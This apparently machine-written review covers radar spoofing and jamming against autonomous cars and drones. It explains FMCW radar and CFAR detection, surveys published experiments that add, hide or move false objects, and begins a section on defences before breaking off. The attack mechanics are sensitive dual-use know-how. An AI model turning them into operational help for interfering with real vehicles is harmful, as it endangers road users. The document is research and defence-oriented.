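# Radar Spoofing, Signal Jamming and Lost Connectivity in Autonomous Cars and Drones

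## How autonomous vehicles use radar and radio signals

Autonomous vehicles are cars, drones and other machines that steer themselves using sensors, some of which are radio receivers. A driverless car usually carries radar, which sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. It also has a satellite-navigation receiver and a mobile-network connection to remote staff who can advise it. A drone depends more heavily on satellite navigation and on the radio link to its operator. All these signals travel through open air, so other transmitters can reach the same antennas. *Jamming* means transmitting interference so that a receiver can no longer recover the signal it needs. *Spoofing* means transmitting or reflecting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. The harm from either depends a good deal on the software that processes the received signals.

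### From sensing to control

Cars and drones process sensor data in much the same order. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) divide the process into perception, localization, prediction, planning and control in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks. Perception turns raw measurements into a list of objects, such as a van 40 metres ahead or a cyclist to the right. Localization works out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and speed to suit. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking in a car, or motor speeds in a drone.

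Each stage works from the output of the previous one and has little means of checking it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call this a trust assumption in *SoK*, a second survey with the same short title (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"). Under this assumption, a perception error can become a wrong forecast of another car's path, and then lead to sudden braking or a collision. But the error can also disappear before it affects the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues argue that a disturbed sensor matters only if the disturbance survives *sensor fusion*, the step that combines several sensors into one estimate, and then changes the vehicle's physical behavior. Fooling a radar on a test bench is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. Most of the 48 attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed used recorded data or simulation, and only some tested the attack in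 the physical world.

The chain has more steps in a car than in a drone. A car needs to know which lane it is in, and satellite positions alone cannot reliably show this. It therefore combines them with camera or lidar measurements (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and compares the result with a detailed map. It also tracks individual objects and predicts their motion, since much of what it must avoid is moving. A drone's software typically focuses on the drone's own position and tilt, and on replanning around obstacles as they appear. In PX4, a widely used open-source flight program, an estimator computes the drone's state from sensor data, and navigation and control software uses that state to control the motors. This software must run quickly, because a multirotor that stops correcting its tilt soon falls. Zhang and colleagues give 400 cycles a second for PX4's innermost control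 loop and 100 to 250 for the loops that follow the path.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, now uses large neural networks that span several of these stages instead of a separate program for each. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries. Another part of the system then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That layer presumably relies on the objects that the perception system detects, in which case it would catch a dangerous trajectory more readily than a false measurement.

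Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and that Tesla's system uses only cameras. Radar spoofing cannot affect a car without radar. The survey by Zhang and colleagues excludes end-to-end networks, so its account of how a false signal spreads applies to the modular chain and may not apply to these newer designs.

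### The radio signals and what they supply

| Signal | In a car | In a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Radar echoes | Distance, direction and relative speed of vehicles and obstacles | Distance to obstacles; in some designs, the drone's own motion |
| Satellite navigation | Absolute position, as a starting point for finding the lane | Absolute position, to correct drifting inertial estimates |
| Operator link | Advice or confirmation from a person at a distance | Flight commands one way, status reports the other |
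| Messages between vehicles | Position, speed and braking of nearby cars that have the equipment | Position reports that other aircraft broadcast |

Radar's main advantage is that it works when cameras do not. Waymo says radar tracks velocity and detects objects through heavy rain, fog and dust. According to Waymo (2026), the imaging radar on its current cars builds dense maps of the distance, velocity and size of objects. Radar generally gives less detail than cameras or lidar and measures direction less precisely. Few driverless cars rely on it alone. The sixth-generation sensor set that Waymo (2024) announced has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view, so when a radar gives a false reading, other sensors will often be covering the same patch of road. Ordinary cars also use radar, for emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, but usually have much less other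 sensor data to check it against.

Satellite navigation (GNSS, the family that includes GPS and Galileo) supplies an absolute position. An onboard inertial unit instead measures acceleration and rotation. It needs no radio signal, so radio jamming doesn't block it, but its small errors add up. A navigation filter corrects this drift with satellite positions and other measurements. According to *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source flight program, a drone can rely on inertial data alone for only a few seconds before its velocity and position errors grow too large. A car that loses satellite positions can also match its camera and lidar measurements against its map.

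Radar can partly replace satellite navigation on a drone. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (Michalczyk, 2026) combines a cheap automotive-style radar with an inertial unit to estimate a small drone's position and velocity without satellites. Because the radar measures the drone's own movement past fixed surroundings, a false echo could corrupt the drone's position estimate, whereas in a car it mostly corrupts the list of obstacles.

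Operator links differ even more between cars and drones. A person giving *remote assistance* to a driverless car advises it or confirms a choice while the car does the driving, but a drone's operator may be flying it. PX4's hardware includes a telemetry radio, which connects the drone to a ground-station computer, and a separate remote-control system for manual flight. When a drone can no longer communicate with its operator, a state called *lost link*, its own software has to control what it does next.

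Messages between vehicles are the least developed of the four signals on the road, and relatively few cars send them today. A car broadcasts its position, speed and braking so that others can react to what their own sensors cannot detect, such as a hard stop three vehicles ahead. The nearest equivalent in the air is the position report that aircraft broadcast through transponders, and PX4 can take these reports as a sensor input.

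### Jamming, spoofing and accidental interference

Spoofing is harder for a vehicle to notice than jamming. A jammer floods the radar's frequency band with strong noise and stops the radar from working, which *mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, points out is easy for the vehicle to notice. A spoofed radar keeps working but reports something plausible but false. A *false-positive attack* makes a sensor report an object that is not there, and a *false-negative attack* makes it miss a real one. Jamming and spoofing can overlap. An attacker can hide a single car by placing interference only around that car's echo, and Zhang and colleagues classify this as spoofing even though it uses jamming. On a communication link, deliberate jamming is one form of *denial of service*, the intentional interruption of communication between sensors, controllers, vehicles or operators.

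*Accidental interference* involves the same physics as a deliberate attack. Radars in different cars share the same bands and pick up one another's transmissions. According to *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023), this interference can overload the receiver, bury weak echoes in noise, produce ghost objects or make the radar lose a real one. The paper also notes that existing remedies rely on the interference being sporadic. An attacker can keep it up for as long as the attack needs and shape it to get past the remedy, so a radar that copes well with heavy traffic may still be vulnerable to attack.

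Researchers also sort attackers by what they know. Khan and colleagues define a *white-box* attacker as having full knowledge of the target system, a *grey-box* attacker as having partial knowledge, and a *black-box* attacker as having only what can be observed from outside. For radar, the relevant knowledge is of the waveform, specifically how fast the frequency sweeps, how often the sweeps repeat and when each group of them begins. Many early spoofing experiments gave the attacker this information. The black-box attacker in Hunt and colleagues' work first listens to the radar and estimates the waveform, and so ends up knowing most of what a white-box attacker knows from the start. Calling a radar attack black-box therefore means only that the attacker needed no advance knowledge of the waveform. The label doesn't indicate how much the attacker knows about the fusion and planning software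 that later uses the radar data.

### How an FMCW radar measures distance

Cars usually use frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar operating at 76 to 81 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. A traditional pulsed radar sends a short burst and times its return. An FMCW radar sends a longer signal whose frequency rises steadily, and converts the delay into a frequency, which is much easier to measure. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), an introduction from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explains the steps.

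One such sweep is a *chirp*. Its slope S is the rate at which the frequency climbs. If the chirp lasts a time T, it covers a bandwidth B = S × T. The chirp travels to an object at distance d, reflects and comes back after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. By then the radar is transmitting a higher frequency than the one coming back. A circuit called a mixer combines the outgoing and incoming signals and produces a new signal at the difference between their frequencies. Because both climb at the same rate, that difference stays constant for as long as they overlap. This is the *beat frequency* f, and it equals the slope times the delay:

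f = 2 S d / c

Turned round, it gives the distance:

d = c f / (2S)

A chirp with a slope of 30 megahertz per microsecond and a duration of 20 microseconds has a bandwidth of 600 megahertz. If a car is 50 metres away, its echo returns after about a third of a microsecond, during which the outgoing frequency has risen by 10 megahertz. The mixer therefore produces a steady 10-megahertz tone, which the formula converts to a distance of 50 metres.

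A real street returns many echoes at once, each with its own delay and its own tone. The radar separates them with a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into the frequencies it contains. A peak in the resulting spectrum marks something reflecting at the corresponding distance. Two objects too close together merge into one peak. A Fourier transform over a time T can separate tones only if they differ by more than about 1/T, and two objects a distance Δd apart produce tones that differ by 2SΔd/c. Setting these equal and writing B for S × T gives the range resolution, the smallest separation in distance at which the radar can tell two objects apart:

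Δd = c / (2B)

A bandwidth of 600 megahertz gives a range resolution of 0.25 metres, so the distance axis divides into cells of that width. Each cell corresponds to 50 kilohertz of beat frequency, and the car at 50 metres falls in the 200th. Resolution depends only on bandwidth, so a chirp that swept the full 4 gigahertz from 77 to 81 gigahertz would resolve 3.75 centimetres.

According to Hunt and colleagues, modern car radars also filter out beat frequencies above 10 to 20 megahertz, partly to keep costs down. With the slope in the example, a 15-megahertz filter limits the radar's range to 75 metres. The filter also removes much of the signal from other transmitters. Another radar's chirp with the same slope gets through only if it arrives within about half a microsecond of the radar's own. With chirps 20 microseconds apart, two uncoordinated radars would line up that well only a few per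 cent of the time, so a spoofer has to arrange the match deliberately.

### How it measures speed

Speed needs more than one chirp. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves only 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds, which shifts the beat frequency by about 40 hertz, hopelessly small against cells of 50 kilohertz. But 0.2 millimetres is a noticeable part of a 4-millimetre wavelength. The *phase* of the beat signal, meaning the point in its cycle at which it starts, changes by about 37 degrees from one chirp to the next. The radar computes speed from that change:

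v = λ Δφ / (4π Tc)

Here v is the object's speed towards or away from the radar, λ is the wavelength, Δφ is the phase change in radians between neighbouring chirps, and Tc is the time from the start of one chirp to the start of the next. If the radar pauses between chirps, Tc is longer than the chirp itself.

Several objects at the same distance share one peak and their phases mix, so two chirps are not enough to separate them. The radar instead sends a series of chirps, typically 256, called a *frame*. It runs one Fourier transform within each chirp to sort the echoes by distance, then a second across all the chirps to sort the echoes in each distance cell by speed. The result is a grid called a range-Doppler map, with distance along one axis, relative speed along the other and echo strength in each cell. Two cars side by side, one braking and one not, occupy the same distance cell but separate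 along the speed axis. The smallest speed difference the radar can distinguish is λ divided by twice the duration of the frame, or about 0.4 metres per second for 256 chirps spaced 20 microseconds apart.

Phase repeats after a full turn, which limits the measurement. A half-turn forward and a half-turn back look the same, so the highest speed the radar can measure without ambiguity is

v_max = λ / (4 Tc)

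With no pause between the example's 20-microsecond chirps, and a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres at 77 gigahertz, the limit is about 49 metres per second, or 175 kilometres per hour. Two cars approaching head-on at a combined 60 metres per second exceed it, and on this measurement alone the oncoming car would appear to be receding at about 37 metres per second, even without an attacker.

### From peaks to objects

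The range-Doppler map also contains noise, reflections from the road and crash barriers, and leftovers from other radars, so the radar has to decide which cells hold real objects. A fixed threshold would do badly, since the background is stronger in some parts of the map than in others. Most radars use a threshold that adapts, under the name *constant false alarm rate* detection, or CFAR. In its commonest form, which Michalczyk describes, the radar averages the map over its antennas and then examines each cell in turn. It skips the immediate neighbours, because a strong echo spills into them, and takes the average power P of N cells a little further out. The threshold for the cell in the middle is

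threshold = α P, with α = N (p^(−1/N) − 1)

where p is the false-alarm probability the designer has chosen. With 16 surrounding cells and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, α is about 12.5: a cell counts as a detection if it is at least 12.5 times as strong as its surroundings.

An echo 20 times as strong as the noise around it passes the threshold. If something doubles the power in the surrounding cells, the threshold rises to 25 times the original noise, and the radar drops the object even though its echo is as strong as before. Hunt and colleagues note that clutter or a second object nearby can cause this in ordinary traffic, and they built a false-negative attack on it. Other versions of CFAR use a ranked value from the surrounding cells instead of the average. Michalczyk cites evidence that CFAR is poorly suited to cluttered settings, and *RadarRGBD A Multi-Sensor Fusion Dataset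 for Perception with RGB-D and mmWave Radar* (2025) warns that the step can discard significant information. CFAR is still in use, though. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026), a study of radar for the moments before a crash, runs CFAR and the clustering step that follows it twice to remove remaining clutter.

Accidental interference also enters at this point, and its effect depends on the other radar's slope. An interfering chirp with exactly the same slope produces a constant tone, as an echo does, and appears as a ghost at some distance. If the slope differs by only 1 per cent, the tone drifts by 6 megahertz over the 20-microsecond chirp and spreads across about 120 distance cells. This may not create a ghost in any one cell, but it raises the background level and, with it, the detection threshold. A chirp with a very different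 slope crosses the receiver's band quickly and leaves a short burst, which the radar can find and blank out.

Even a good threshold lets some noise through. On a map of 256 by 256 cells, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 still yields six or seven false detections per frame. A single car may also fill several cells, because its bumper, wheels and mirrors all reflect the signal. The usual clustering method, DBSCAN, deals with both problems by grouping detections that lie close together and discarding isolated ones as noise. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) uses a modified version that clusters asymmetrically to collect the detections from one extended vehicle.

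The radar finds direction by comparing the same echo at several antennas. An object off to one side is slightly further from one antenna than from the next, and the extra path produces another phase difference. This method works best straight ahead and gets worse towards the sides. More antennas make it more precise, and designers can get some of the same effect with fewer antennas by combining every transmitting antenna with every receiving one, so that three transmitters and four receivers act like twelve receivers. Even so, Michalczyk calls distance and speed the most precise outputs of small, cheap radars. The radar then produces a *radar point cloud*, a list of detections with a distance, a direction and a relative speed for each. The car's perception software usually receives this list rather than the radio signal itself.

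### Timing, and the missing check on echoes

Because a radar infers distance from delay, small timing errors can visibly misplace a false object. Radio waves travel 6 metres in 20 nanoseconds, and the radar halves that distance because a real echo travels out and back. A false echo that reaches the antenna 20 nanoseconds later than intended therefore makes the object appear 3 metres too far away. The error doesn't depend on the chirp slope, so it is the same for any FMCW radar. Hunt and colleagues give this figure for an attacker who misjudges when the radar's frame begins. Three metres is most of a car's length, so an attacker who generates false chirps has to match the target radar's timing to within billionths of a second. An attacker who alters and reflects the radar's own signal, as Vennam and colleagues did, avoids much of that difficulty because the reflected signal already has the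 right timing.

Signal strength is less of an obstacle to spoofing, because a modest transmitter can match the reflection of a whole car. A real echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, since the radar's signal spreads out on the way to the object and the reflection spreads out on the way back. A signal sent straight at the radar weakens only with the square of the distance.

Once a false signal has roughly the right slope, timing and strength, no later stage of an ordinary radar checks where it came from. The mixer combines whatever arrives with the outgoing chirp. The Fourier transforms sort the result by frequency, the threshold tests how far each peak stands above its surroundings, and the clustering checks whether it has neighbours. The chirps in an ordinary radar frame are identical and, unlike a secure digital message, carry no code that the receiver can check against a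 key, so the radar cannot tell its own echo from a good imitation.

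## Experiments that add, hide or move objects on radar

An attacker who can imitate a radar's echoes can make the radar report an object that isn't there, miss one that is, or put a real object in the wrong place. Researchers have produced all three results in physical tests. Between 2020 and 2024, their experiments removed the need for a cable between attacker and radar, then the need to match the radar's timing, and then the need for most of the advance knowledge of its signal. But the best accuracy figures come from simulation, and every physical test left out some important part of real traffic.

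### How the three attacks work

To add an object, the attacker sends the radar a copy of its own chirps, with a delay that matches the intended distance and phase changes that match the intended speed. The distance and speed readings have to agree over time, since an object closing at 10 metres per second should also get 10 metres nearer every second. Hunt and colleagues therefore moved their false objects slightly in each frame, so that the error could reach tracking and prediction software.

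The signal strength has to be plausible too. As a real car approaches from 35 metres to 5 metres, its echo grows by a factor of about 2,400. A radar that checks signal strength could detect a false car whose signal stayed constant over the same approach.

An attacker can hide an object without cancelling its echo by placing a blurred false signal around it, which raises the radar's detection threshold. With the earlier threshold of 12.5 times the surrounding average, a car's echo 200 times as strong as the noise is detected. Suppose the attacker adds interference 20 times as strong as the noise to the car's cell and its neighbours. The threshold rises to about 260 times the noise, but the car's cell reaches only about 220, so the radar fails to detect the car. It doesn't report the interference either, because no cell in the blurred patch is far enough above the others.

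Hunt and colleagues blurred their signal over an extra 1 to 3 metres of distance and over a range of speeds. The resulting patch is obvious to anyone looking at the map, but most car radars examine only what passes the threshold. The patch is also too small to change the map's average noise much, so they argue that a simple noise monitor would probably miss it.

An attacker can make a car appear to change course on radar by hiding the real car and adding a false one elsewhere. Hunt and colleagues call this a translation attack.

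### Attacks on a radar whose signal is known

Most early experiments connected the attacker to the radar by cable. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) were among the first to send convincing false echoes through the air. They mounted a 60-gigahertz radar on the roof of a test car and drove the car at about 16 kilometres per hour through an empty car park, past transmitters at the roadside. The radar showed obstacles that did not exist, in one test 13 metres ahead of the car.

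The attackers in this experiment knew the radar's waveform from its data sheet and tracked the car with their own radar. They could reliably deceive the car's radar from up to 26 metres away, but only from within about 10 degrees of straight ahead. The paper attributes the 26-metre range to the transmitter's limited power, so it is not a physical limit.

In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) focused on making a false object's distance and speed agree. They objected that Sun and colleagues had faked motion by shifting the false object between frames, which a radar that measures speed directly could detect, although Sun and colleagues also describe changing the phase. Komissarov and Wool's attacker is a single car driving in front of the victim. It receives the first few chirps to determine the radar's timing, then answers the rest with false echoes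 whose delay and phase it controls separately.

They tested two scenarios 15 times each. In the first, the car in front seemed to brake at 10 metres per second squared, and the measured distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In the second, it seemed to accelerate away at the same rate. The measured speeds stayed close to the intended ones. The distance errors were about as large as the radar's range resolution, which is over 5 metres at the 28 megahertz bandwidth used here.

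Komissarov and Wool say that the victim could not distinguish these events from real ones. Their claim is more convincing for the braking than for the acceleration. A car accelerating at 10 metres per second squared would go from 0 to 100 kilometres per hour in 2.8 seconds, which few road cars can do, so a simple plausibility check might reject the false acceleration.

The experiment also left out most of the difficulty of attacking a real car. The attacker knew all the radar's settings. The two devices worked at 1 gigahertz and were joined by 15-metre cables, so there were no other echoes, and the true distance never changed.

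In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) removed the cable at 77 gigahertz, the frequency that modern cars use. They placed two identical automotive-grade radars 4 metres apart and used one to attack the other. Synchronizing the two was harder than earlier work had suggested, because even identical radars have clocks that run at slightly different rates, and a radar of this kind may listen for only about 1 per cent of each frame. In their first attempt, they resorted to sending the timing pulses through a cable.

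Their second attacker knew the shape of the victim's chirps but did not try to match their timing. The attacking radar repeated its chirps slightly faster than the victim's radar did, so some fell within the victim's listening periods. This was enough to create false objects both in front of the attacking radar and behind it. The timing mismatch also made the false objects drift, which the victim's radar registered as motion.

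The attacker had little control over that motion. The false objects approached at about 0.016 metres per second, far slower than moving traffic. The paper describes the victim as measuring distance and direction, so this speed seems to come from the objects' drift rather than a Doppler reading. Walls and other surfaces also reflected the attacker's signal, creating extra, unplanned false objects.

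Ordean and Garcia also hid real objects by raising the noise. When the victim used the common detector that averages the surrounding cells, every real object disappeared. A detector that used a ranked value from those cells instead still found one object, a metal reflector built to return a strong echo. It is unclear how far this result applies to production radars, because the averaging detector had a false-alarm probability of 0.39, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the example above. At 0.39, the paper's formula puts the detection threshold slightly below the average of the surrounding cells.

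Ordean and Garcia had already published the basic effect when Hunt and colleagues described their own hiding attack as the first. The later attack was more selective because it hid one chosen car, whereas Ordean and Garcia's noise covered the whole scene.

### Reflecting the radar's own signal

An attacker who reflects the radar's own signal does not need to match its timing. In the mmSpoof experiment, Vennam and colleagues received the radar's signal, shifted its frequency slightly and sent it straight back.

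Delaying the reflection could only make an object look farther away, since no device can return a signal before receiving it. Shifting the reflection's frequency can make the object look nearer or farther, because the radar calculates distance from frequency.

But the same shift also changes the phase from chirp to chirp, which changes the measured speed. If an attacker chose the shift only to set the distance, the measured speed would be arbitrary, and a car that jumped 10 metres closer while it appeared to be moving away would be suspicious. Vennam and colleagues solved this by using the ambiguity described earlier, where speeds beyond the radar's limit wrap round. As the shift grows, the speed reading cycles through its whole range each time the distance reading changes by about 30 centimetres. An attacker can therefore set the distance with large changes to the shift, then adjust it slightly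 to set the speed.

The attacker still has to know how many metres a given shift produces, and this depends on the slope and spacing of the chirps. The device estimated both by listening. In 100 trials at 5 to 100 metres, its median errors were below 0.05 per cent. So mmSpoof already needed no advance knowledge of the radar's settings, a step that often goes to MadRadar a year later. (Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper.)

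Vennam and colleagues tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24-gigahertz radar. In stationary tests at 30 to 100 metres, they changed the measured distance alone, the measured speed alone, and both together. They also made a car 35 metres away appear at 25, 15 and 5 metres, raising the signal strength to match each distance. They then drove the radar past the stationary device in a car, and added 30 metres to the true distance and 2 metres per second to the true speed.

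The moving tests produced more than 400 measurements. The median error was 1.8 per cent for distance, or about half a metre at an intended distance of 30 metres, and 2.7 per cent for speed. The worst distance error was about 7 per cent. The paper presents the median errors as "success rates" of 98 and 97 per cent. These rates describe how close the readings came to the intended values, not how often the attack worked.

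The mmSpoof test is the strongest outdoor evidence among these experiments, though the 24-gigahertz band makes the attack easier. The band is only 250 megahertz wide, and the device could receive almost all of it at once. Modern car radars can sweep up to 4 gigahertz. mmSpoof also did not remove the real car's echo. It sent back a stronger signal, so a radar that lists several objects might still list the real car.

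### Attacking an unknown radar

An attacker with ordinary radar hardware would struggle to learn an unfamiliar 77-gigahertz signal, because the filter that blocks other radars' chirps also blocks most of that signal.

Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, showed in simulation that an attacker can work out a radar's unknown chirps by listening repeatedly. The attacker records when the chirps cross the frequency it is listening to and infers the rest of the signal from the pattern of crossings. It must also correct continually for clock drift and relative movement. If this works on real hardware, an attack would not need an expensive laboratory receiver.

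MadRadar, by Hunt and colleagues, monitors a wide band and generates its own chirps. Unlike mmSpoof, it must therefore predict when each of the radar's frames will begin. It does this by estimating the chirp slope, the chirp spacing and the interval between frames. This takes six frames, or about 0.18 seconds at 33 frames a second, which is the maximum rate for a car radar according to the paper.

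The well-known accuracy figures come from simulation. In 100 simulated scenarios against a short-range radar, 90 per cent of the successful false objects fell within 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the intended values. For a long-range radar, the figures were 1.28 metres and 0.04 metres per second. These statistics exclude the frames in which the attack failed, which made up as much as 10 per cent of the total. Among the successes, a few large misses raised the average distance error for the short-range radar to 4.29 metres.

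The physical prototype was much less precise. It operated at 1.5 gigahertz, about a fiftieth of a car radar's frequency, against a radar the team had built for the purpose. In 100 trials, 90 per cent of the false objects came within 9.67 metres and 1.80 metres per second of the target distance and speed.

Most of that difference comes from the prototype's narrow bandwidth, which limited its range resolution to about 6 metres. When Hunt and colleagues simulated the same physical trials, they predicted slightly larger distance errors than they had measured. This is a good reason to trust the simulated distances at 1.5 gigahertz, but a weaker reason to trust them at 77 gigahertz, where the attacker would have to predict timing far more accurately than the prototype did. The simulation underestimated speed errors because it ignored small random phase errors in the hardware.

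In the physical demonstration of hiding, the attacker and the radar were 15 metres apart while a real car drove away at about 9 metres per second. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 metres away. In the demonstration of moving, the radar lost the real car and instead reported one coming towards it.

The team repeated the moving attack with both vehicles in motion. The attacking car drove away from the victim at 13 metres per second, and the victim followed at 4.5 metres per second. The victim's radar showed a car 100 metres ahead and approaching at 12 metres per second. It detected the attacking car's true position only after the attack ended.

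In *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, Duke University's account of the project, Kingery (2024) says the team attacked "real-world radar systems in actual cars moving at roadway speeds". The team used real cars, but the radar was the 1.5-gigahertz prototype, and its signals were processed after the drive. In a March 2026 seminar abstract, Hunt and colleagues still described the same prototype and did not mention a version at car-radar frequencies.

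### False directions

Neither mmSpoof nor MadRadar can control the direction in which a false object appears. The radar calculates direction from the angle at which the signal arrives, so the object appears in line with the attacker. To put a false car in the victim's lane, the attacker has to be in that lane or directly beyond it.

Sun and colleagues got round this by using two transmitters. If signals from two directions are similar enough, the radar's direction-finding can merge them and report one object between them. With transmitters 10 degrees to either side, they made a false object appear at 3 degrees, then moved it to 7 degrees by changing the balance of power. At 40 metres, an error of 6 degrees shifts a car's apparent position about 4 metres sideways, which is more than the width of a lane.

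Their control over direction may have been less precise than the paper suggests. By its formula, two synchronized transmitters should produce an object at the average of their directions. For transmitters at −10 and +7 degrees, the average is −1.5 degrees, but the radar reported an object at 4 degrees. Ordean and Garcia also produced false objects at different angles, using two antennas on a single device, but all the objects appeared at the same distance.

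*Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) presents GhostRadar, which creates false objects at chosen distances and angles. In a simulator that traces the paths of radar waves, its average errors were 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle. The angular error shifts an object further sideways as distance grows. At 50 metres the shift is 2.3 metres, which could easily put a false car on the wrong side of a lane marking. The two earlier experiments had already generated false targets at different angles with real radars, although the paper says that existing research cannot do this. GhostRadar may well offer finer control, but only a physical test could show that.

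### Surfaces that change a radar's view

An attacker can also change what a radar detects without transmitting anything. The strength of an echo depends on the object's shape and material, and a patterned surface can strengthen, weaken or redirect the echo. The attacker does not have to time anything to the radar's signal, because the surface acts on whatever signal reaches it.

*Optically Transparent Meta-Grating Embedded in Rear Windshields for Automotive Radar Detection* (2026) proposes using this effect for safety, with a transparent grating in a car's rear window that reflects more of the signal back to the radar behind. Raising a car's effective reflecting area from 10 to 1,000 square metres would make its echo 100 times stronger. Detection distance grows with the fourth root of echo strength, so a radar could detect the car from about 3.2 times as far away. A surface with the opposite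 effect would shorten that distance.

In MetaWave (2023), Chen and colleagues used tags made from such materials to mislead millimetre-wave sensors. Hunt and colleagues point out that a fixed patch cannot move its false object during an attack, and that someone has to design each patch for a particular radar, setting and purpose. A false car that approaches at a steady speed is therefore much harder to produce with a patch than with a transmitter. A patch that only has to disrupt detection of a parked vehicle has fewer of these problems.

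A surface whose properties change over time is more flexible. *Broadband Radar Invisibility with Time-Dependent Metasurfaces* (2021) describes one that adjusts the phase of its reflection to cancel the effect of its own movement, making a moving target appear stationary. The surface requires little knowledge of the radar and transmits nothing. The experiment did not involve cars, and the surface hides the target's speed but not its presence. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) also covers engineered surfaces, but deals with wireless sensing in general.

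### Limits of the attacks

No physical test so far combines a 77-gigahertz radar, realistic distances, moving traffic and an unknown signal.

| Physical test | Radar frequency | Path of the false signal | Distance to the radar | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 60 GHz | Air | Up to 26 m | Victim car at about 16 km/h |
| Komissarov and Wool | 1 GHz | Cable | Adjusted to read 60 m | None |
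| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz | Air | 4 m | None |
| Vennam and colleagues | 24 GHz | Air | 30–100 m when stationary | Victim car in some tests |
| Hunt and colleagues | 1.5 GHz | Air | 15 m when stationary | Both cars in one test |

Distance and power limit hiding objects more than adding them. A modest transmitter can imitate a car's echo, but to hide a car, the attacker's signal has to mask the real echo, which grows very quickly as the car gets closer. In simulations with the attacker 75 metres away, Hunt and colleagues found that the signal and the echo were about equally strong for a car 25 metres from the radar. Beyond that distance, the radar's chance of detecting the car fell steeply. At 12.5 metres, the real echo would be 16 times as strong as the attacker's signal. A car about to be hit is therefore the hardest to hide, although a driver or a braking system may need to react well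 before it is 25 metres away.

According to Kingery, Hunt warned that a signal strong enough to flood the radar's whole field of view would immediately reveal that something was wrong. The attacker has to keep the signal's strength within a range that changes as the vehicles move.

The attacker also needs to know more about the scene when vehicles are moving. MadRadar needs the position and speed of the vehicles involved to place a false object at an exact position or hide a real one. The mmSpoof device can add a fixed offset without this information, but needs it to make the radar show a particular distance. In the stationary tests, the researchers could measure these values in advance. On a road, the attacker would have to track them continually and keep a clear path to the radar despite passing vehicles.

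All these experiments also judge success mainly by the radar's output. Hunt and colleagues say that they attacked only the radar and that a car's other sensors might defeat the attack. Sun and colleagues passed the false detections to driving software, but did not let the software crash a real car. Changing the radar's signal from frame to frame would also disrupt several of the attacks, some more than others.

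*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing from Wi-Fi to car radar, treats forged signals separately from attacks on the learned models that interpret signals. The experiments described here used forged signals and tested conventional processing with a fixed detection rule. A neural network using the same radar data might respond quite differently.

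### Use outside research

In every case these papers describe, researchers themselves made false objects appear or real ones disappear, usually with their own radar or test vehicle. None of the papers reports a malicious radar attack on a public road. Kingery opens by imagining hijackers who use a false oncoming car to force a vehicle into a ditch, but calls this ambush science fiction, "at least for the moment".

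The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for a more visible crime. An ordinary radar does not record where a signal came from, and a car that braked for a false object would behave much like one that braked because of a software fault. Investigators who had only the list of detected objects might not be able to tell which had happened.

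## Defences inside the radar

An ordinary radar accepts false echoes because its chirps are predictable and it cannot check who sent an echo. Most defences inside the radar make the chirps less predictable by varying them at random and checking the echo for the same variation. The variation is secret until the radar transmits, so an attacker who has to guess the next chirp will usually get it wrong. Far fewer defences work against an attacker who reflects the actual chirp, since this requires no guessing.

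*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) groups defences by purpose. Prevention stops a false signal from matching what the radar expects, detection warns that a false signal is present, and mitigation reduces its effect so that the radar can still recover the true scene. A single technique can serve more than one purpose. The survey covers radar in general, including military radar, where attackers are better equipped. In the 1990s, military jammers gained digital memories that can record a radar's signal and replay it almost perfectly. Jammers and defences have developed in response to each other since then.

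The main way to judge a car radar defence is by which of two kinds of attacker it stops. A *predicting attacker*, such as MadRadar, generates its own chirps and must predict the radar's next one. A *reflecting attacker*, such as mmSpoof, returns the radar's chirp with a small frequency shift.

| Defence | Effect on a predicting attacker | Effect on a reflecting attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
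| Random phase | Smears the false object across speeds | None | Precise phase control |
| Random starting frequency | Filters out most false chirps | None, if the device covers the whole band | Extra processing to rejoin the pieces |
| Random pauses | Exposes an attacker who keeps transmitting | None | A few lost chirps |
| Random slope | Blurs or removes the false object | Makes the false distance jump, unless the attacker measures each slope in time | Lower speed range or resolution |
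| Random spacing | Spoils the attacker's timing | Smears an object whose distance is false | More computation |

### Making the next chirp unpredictable

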